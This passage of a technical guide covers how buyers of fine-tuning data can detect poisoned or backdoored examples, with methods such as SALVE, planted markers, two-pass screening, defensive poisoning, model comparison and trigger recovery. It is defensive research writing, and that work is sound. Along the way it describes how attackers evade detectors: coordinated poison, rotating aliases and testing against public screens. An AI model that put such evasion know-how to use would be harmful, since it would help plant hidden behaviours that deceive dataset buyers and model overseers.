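Reading many examples together has had mixed results. In the discussion of *subliminal learning across models*, a commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples of each of five covert sets and an explanation of the attack. It identified New York City, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers behind the post then retested the three sets it had identified, telling Claude only that the data might be poisoned. It recognised Stalin again, but thought that the New York set promoted hallucinations and that the United Kingdom set suppressed design skills. These were single, informal trials, and newer models may do better.

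### Recovering a hidden instruction

The strongest evidence for checking a whole batch comes from SALVE, the method of Hu and colleagues. It looks for the system prompt that makes the responses in a dataset most likely. Suppose a model wrote the responses $y$ under a hidden instruction $s^*$. The average loss of the same model under another instruction $s$ is

$$L(s) = H + D\big(p(y \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, s)\big)$$

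where $H$ is the unavoidable uncertainty in the responses and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of predictions differ. $D$ is zero when $s = s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive for every other instruction. With enough data, the hidden instruction therefore fits the batch better than any other.

Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search:

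1. It places 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and trains them to predict the responses, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict 256 of the training examples.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from a model told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and got feedback on how well each one fitted, but it named the animal in none of 20 runs. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that barely changed the preferences of the model trained on it, so a detection doesn't prove that the batch would do harm.

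They then diluted the data with unrelated numbers. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportions of poisoned data that began to change the model's preference in training. This is encouraging for a buyer, who can tolerate poison too dilute to have an effect.

The method also worked on real preference pairs. Hu and colleagues tested it on subsets of 25,000 pairs, chosen from 740,000 to make a model sycophantic or misaligned. An auditing model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training would change the model's behaviour. For almost all five models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. But some runs on the poisoned subsets failed, including one that recovered an offer to recommend a film, so a buyer should run the method several times.

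A mixed fine-tuning batch would be harder because one prompt can describe only the strongest tendencies in the data, and in a purchased batch those will probably be the format and tone that the buyer ordered. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing varied data into parts and finding a prompt for each. They have tested SALVE only on data built to have a hidden effect. It was much less reliable when the trait came from adjusting the internal activity of the model that wrote the data instead of instructing that model. In about a third of those runs, SALVE considered a prompt that named the animal but chose a different prompt.

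SALVE describes the batch without identifying which examples are responsible. When the tendency runs through the whole delivery, removing a few examples would not help. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that wrote the data, which a buyer could also do for the sycophantic preference pairs. The model may openly show a preference that is not apparent in its paraphrases, but the buyer has to rely on the vendor to name the right model and disclose any instructions that model was given.

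## Testing the screen and deciding what to do with a batch

Many detectors have caught nearly all the poison in some tests and almost none in others, so a buyer can't rely on a published detection rate. The buyer can instead measure the rate on its own data by planting harmless examples in a batch and counting how many the screen finds.

### Planting markers

A marker is an imitation of a poisoned example that ties a feature of the prompt to a harmless habit in the response, such as mentioning tulips whenever the prompt is about trains. The buyer keeps a private list of the markers, runs the screen, compares the flags with the list and removes every marker before the real training.

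Detection depends heavily on the type of trigger, so the buyer should run separate tests for a rare string, an ordinary phrase, a topic, a writing style and a habit with no trigger. The planted habit should be a fixed sentence in some tests and vary in wording in others, because several detectors mainly find repeated output. In preference data, the buyer can swap the labels of some pairs, including pairs where a trusted model barely prefers one response.

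A realistic number for a batch of 50,000 is 50 to 250 markers of one type. Each type should have its own copy of the batch, because putting 250 of each of the five types into the same copy would raise the total share of markers to 2.5%. Small sets give only rough estimates. If the screen finds all 50 markers, its true detection rate could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test with new markers narrows this range without raising the share.

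The buyer should make the markers by rewriting examples already in the batch. Markers from another source might differ in length or format, and the screen could find them for that reason alone. The reviewers shouldn't know how many markers a copy contains or what type they are, and some copies should contain none. A reviewer who expects 50 markers may keep looking until the list has about 50 entries. The buyer can also use the unmarked copies to estimate the false positive rate. Real poison could inflate this estimate, but a poison share of 0.5% would add at most half a percentage point.

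The buyer should fix thresholds using data from another source before scoring the batch. A buyer who adjusts a threshold until the screen finds the markers has learned only how to find those markers, so measuring the detection rate requires a new set of markers.

If the detector uses a trial run, the buyer should also check that the trial model learned the habit. If it did not, missing the markers would be only weak evidence that the detector works poorly.

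The test covers only patterns the buyer thought of. A screen that finds every marker may still miss covert poison, whose examples look ordinary when read one at a time.

### Why published results look too good

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. The papers most often tested poison shares of 1% and 5%, and only about 5% of them tested 0.5%. Over 73% of the defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10, both small image sets. Most attacks were dirty-label and had visible triggers, and most papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

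Abad and colleagues then ran about 2,800 experiments of their own on three image sets. Spectral signatures often kept the model accurate but left the backdoor working. On ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high. On CIFAR-100, it stopped a clean-label attack only by cutting accuracy below 10%.

Some tests also let the detector flag exactly as many examples as are poisoned, but buyers have to guess this number. If a buyer flags 2% of the examples when only 0.5% are poisoned, at most 25% of the flagged examples will be poisoned, even if the detector ranks them perfectly. Tests are also too easy when every poisoned response ends with the same sentence, as in the tests of RFTC and the gradient methods.

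Finally, only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed accounted for an attacker who adapts to the defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that such an attacker can get past methods that remove outliers. They tested five of these methods on simple classifiers, including removal by loss and by distance from neighbouring examples. Earlier attacks, designed without the defences in mind, all failed. New attacks designed to evade the defences raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% with 3% poison, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

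The new attacks worked because the poisoned examples were coordinated. An example far from all the clean data still passes a nearest-neighbour test if other poisoned examples surround it. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data and the training procedure and wanted to cause errors in general, so the numbers do not apply to backdoors in language models. But like that attacker, a dishonest vendor has inside knowledge, because it holds the whole batch and can run any public detector on it before delivery. The buyer should therefore keep its thresholds and some of its checks private, and ask a colleague who knows the screen to design markers that might evade it.

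### Two passes over one batch

Suppose again that a batch of 50,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a first pass catches 95% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. People or a strong language model then read the flagged examples more carefully. This second pass catches 90% of the poisoned examples it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

| Stage | Poisoned | Clean | Poisoned share |
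|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 250 | 49,750 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the first pass | 237 | 2,488 | 8.7% |
| Confirmed by the second pass | 214 | 50 | 81% |
| Left if the buyer removes only confirmed examples | 36 | 49,700 | 0.07% |

If the two passes make independent errors, the combined detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Reading the flagged examples at two minutes each takes 91 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole batch.

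The second pass gives a much better list of suspects, but if the buyer removes only those, 36 poisoned examples remain. By the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama runs, these would give an attack success rate of about 82%. Removing everything the first pass flagged would lower the rate to about 15%, but would also discard 5% of the clean data. A buyer should therefore use the second-pass list to learn what the poison looks like, and the first-pass list, or a search for the pattern, to remove it.

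These results are worse when both passes make the same mistakes. The first pass tends to flag clean examples that are unusual, such as dangerous requests for refusal training, and the second pass may flag them too. In the worst case, the first pass flags all 995 clean examples that the second pass would wrongly flag in the full batch. The final list would then contain 214 poisoned and 995 clean examples, and its precision would fall from 81% to 18%.

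The buyer might also run the second pass on the examples that the first pass cleared, to find the 12 or 13 poisoned ones it missed. If the two passes' errors are independent, only about one would remain. But if the first pass missed them because nothing in their text looks wrong, the second may miss them all. And if neither pass can detect this kind of poison, each will flag poisoned examples about as often as clean ones. The first would then flag about 12 of the 250 and the second probably none, so the result would look like that of a clean batch.

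Markers can show whether two passes tend to miss the same examples. If each pass misses 10% of the markers and their errors are independent, both should miss about 1%. If both miss the same 8%, their errors mostly overlap, and the buyer should replace one pass with a method that uses different evidence, such as word counts or gradients.

### Judging the batch

Cleaning a batch requires finding nearly every poisoned example, but a few are enough to show that something is wrong with it. If 8.7% of the first-pass flags are poisoned, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn flags include at least one poisoned example is

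$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^n$$

A random sample of 50 flagged examples has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and reading the sample takes less than two hours. If the 50 examples were drawn from the whole batch, the chance would be only 22%. If the batch had only 50 poisoned examples, 1.9% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, and the buyer would need to read about 160 of them for a 95% chance that at least one was poisoned.

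The reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned example after the screen flags it. If each poisoned example has a 10% chance of looking wrong to the reviewer, reading 50 flagged examples gives only a 35% chance of finding at least one.

Rejecting a batch for a single suspicious example would also be too strict. A reviewer who wrongly suspects 2% of clean examples would suspect at least one of 50 flagged examples from a clean batch 64% of the time. Requiring three suspicious examples lowers that to 8%, while a reviewer who recognises 90% of the poison would still catch the poisoned batch 87% of the time. The buyer can also check whether the suspicious examples have something in common, because three answers that recommend the same bank are much stronger evidence than three unrelated oddities.

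### Reject, quarantine, filter or defend

The table compares the options for the same batch. The attack success rates come from the formula by Souly and colleagues, so they are rough and apply only to backdoors like the one in their study.

| Option | Poisoned examples used in training | Clean examples lost | Estimated attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the batch | 0 | 49,750 | none from this batch |
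| Quarantine it | 0 for now | 0 for now | none for now |
| Remove all first-pass flags | 12 | 2,488 | 15% |
| Remove only confirmed examples | 36 | 50 | 82% |
| Train with a defence | 250 | about 2,000 replaced | unknown at this share |

The natural response to an unexplained alarm is to quarantine the batch, keeping it out of the training data while the buyer reads more flagged examples, runs a trial and questions the vendor. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), official guidance for buyers of AI systems now recommends quarantine measures and data tests before full adoption.

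Filtering makes the most sense once the buyer knows what the poisoned examples have in common. If the confirmed examples all contain one phrase or concern one company, a direct search can find most of the others, including those that both passes missed. The buyer can then remove every match, even clean ones, and buy replacements elsewhere. Without a pattern, the buyer can't tell whether the filter has removed enough. If the evidence points to a deliberate attack, rejecting the batch is safer, because the attackers may have planted something else that the screen missed.

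The last option is to train on the batch with a method that weakens backdoors without finding the poisoned examples. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* does this through "defensive poisoning":

1. The developer replaces 4% of the data with examples of its own. These contain four rare strings, each paired with a string of random words as the response.
2. The model trains on all the data and learns both the developer's backdoors and the attacker's. They partly merge, so that the attacker's trigger sometimes produces the developer's nonsense, and the reverse.
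3. The developer adds its own triggers to 128 clean examples and trains the model to give the normal responses anyway. This should weaken the attacker's backdoor too, because the model handles both kinds of trigger in a similar way.

On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced the success rates of eight attacks to at most 3.7%. The triggers included a style and a sentence structure as well as inserted text. Further training on the 128 clean examples alone was much less effective. Backdoors triggered by an inserted sentence or a sentence structure still worked at least 69% of the time.

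After the defence, the larger model followed only 77% to 89% of test instructions correctly, compared with 90% after ordinary training on clean data. On a smaller model, four defensive triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. A buyer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell whether attack success is low or high, though they could test the defence with a separate set of planted markers.

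All the attacks in these tests poisoned 20% of the data. If only 0.5% were poisoned, the attacker's backdoor might be too weak to merge with the developer's, or it might be easier to remove, and no test shows which. For now, defensive poisoning is best used as an extra precaution for data that has already passed the screen.

### Comparing models trained with and without the batch

A trial run also lets the buyer look for the effect of the poison instead of the poison itself. The buyer trains one model with the suspect batch and another with the same number of trusted examples in its place. Both should start from the same weights and use the same settings. Repeating the comparison with other random seeds shows how much harmless runs differ by chance.

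Choosing which prompts to test is the hard part. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method for poison like that in PoisonForge, where the task itself triggers the planted content. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model.

To find tasks worth examining, the method gives both models 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks, each followed by the start of a response by the base model. At every token it measures how far the models' predictions $p$ and $q$ for the next token differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

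$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each task's score is the average over its prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks form a shortlist. The method then samples up to 90 responses per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that the base model never used. It raises an alarm if one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

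Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from two families, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They called an attack successful if at least 60% of the responses on the target task contained the planted content.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Target task on the shortlist | 73 | 81 |
| Alarm when given the target task | 64 | 68 |
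| Full method reports the correct task | 56 | 61 |
| Successful attacks | 53 | 49 |
| Of these, alarm when given the target task | 49 | 46 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The full method identified the correct task for 45 of the 53 successful attacks on Llama (85%), but for only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. A weaker attack can still matter. For example, a model that recommends a particular bank in a third of its answers would fall well below the threshold for success.

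The method flagged one of the 30 models (3.3%) in the main clean set, and one or two of 48 other clean models, each trained on a different task. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be much higher. Even at 3.3%, only about a fifth of the alarms would be real if one batch in 100 carried a successful attack and the method detected 85% of those attacks.

The comparison with the base model kept false alarms low. Without it, the search caught 107 of the 108 Llama models when given the target task, but also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models. The shortlist helped too, because searching all 141 tasks flagged 21 clean models. The remaining false alarms came from harmless words that fine-tuning had introduced, such as "make sure" in dialogue summaries. A control model trained on similar data from another vendor might remove some of these.

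The method had more trouble with varied training data. When Sun and colleagues used 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, it reported the correct task for at most two of 12 poisoned models. A shortlist of ten tasks raised this to eight. The method also needs the target task among its candidates, and classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean when the task was missing. A buyer can take the candidate tasks from the batch it holds. However, an attack evaded the search by varying the wording of its planted content, rotating a name among five aliases.

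Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares representations instead of responses. For 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts, the method subtracts the base model's representation $h_{\text{base}}$ from the fine-tuned model's $h_{\text{tuned}}$. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference as features, and the method sets those that mostly reflect style to zero. The score is the squared length of what remains:

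$$S(x) = \big\|\text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}))\big)\big\|^2$$

Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and "mask" removes the style features. The method flags a model whose average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tuned models.

In the main test, harmful medical advice made up 1% to 20% of the training data for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC was 1.000 at every share, and the threshold caught all the models trained on data with 1% harmful advice. The false positive rate of under 2.5% follows from the choice of threshold and assumes that clean scores are roughly normally distributed. Three other models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, were also tested, and one reached an AUROC of only about 0.82. Training the main model with LoRA, as many buyers would, gave an AUROC of 0.82 to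 0.86.

The main result may reflect something other than the amount of harmful data. Contaminated and clean models differed by about three standard deviations at every share, although 20% contamination should change a model far more than 1%. By the paper's own estimate of how the score grows with contamination, 1% should have moved it by only about 0.4 standard deviations. The advice also had no trigger and was openly harmful, so a language-model judge might have found it in the batch.

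Neither method was designed to find a secret phrase. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that the models were abnormal but hard to recover the trigger. When they added words from the vocabulary to harmful prompts one at a time, the planted trigger usually overcame the model's refusal, but so did many other words. An automated search for text that defeats refusals found general jailbreaks but never the trigger. A method based on the Hessian recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

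Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do, but they assume that the defender has no training data. A buyer has the batch and can take frequent phrases from it, add each one to a set of test prompts, and run the prompts on a model trained with the batch and one trained without it. A phrase that changes the behaviour of only the first model is a strong candidate for the backdoor's trigger, because a general jailbreak should affect both.

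An auditing agent can run many of these tests. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that tools which produce good evidence on their own often fail to help an agent reach the right conclusion, so a person should also read the transcripts.

### What to keep and what to ask the vendor

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, advises data buyers to check a dataset before taking it in, sign it digitally on arrival, and log later changes in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also advises them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. Ideally, suppliers would describe how they filter their data and provide test results.

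These measures show who had the file and whether it changed, but not whether it was clean when the vendor signed it. According to the guidance, it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious data.

Adding clean data to outnumber the poison, as the NSA suggests, does little against most backdoors that researchers have measured. The NSA also advises that suspicious data "should not be stored", but a buyer who deletes a suspect batch loses the evidence. It is better to keep one sealed copy where no training job can reach it.

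With that copy, the buyer should keep:

- the cryptographic hash of the file as delivered, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file;
- the detector versions, settings and thresholds, with proof that the buyer fixed them before scoring the batch;
- every flag and score, the reviewers' verdicts, and a random sample of unflagged examples that they judged in the same way;
- the trial models, their random seeds and the prompts on which they differed.

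The reviewers should judge each example before they know who wrote it. The buyer can then count the suspicious examples per annotator, as with disagreements over preference pairs.

The vendor should be able to say which person or model produced each response, what instructions any model received, which examples the vendor edited or discarded, and where it obtained material it did not write. The buyer can ask for raw annotations and for new answers to some of the same prompts from different people. The buyer should secure these rights in the contract, along with the right to reject a batch on agreed statistical evidence, because a vendor has little reason to grant them after a batch has been flagged.

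At first, the buyer should ask the vendor about a mixture of flagged and ordinary examples, without saying which are which, rather than send the full list of flags. The full list would show a dishonest vendor which poisoned examples got through, and so how to evade the screen next time.
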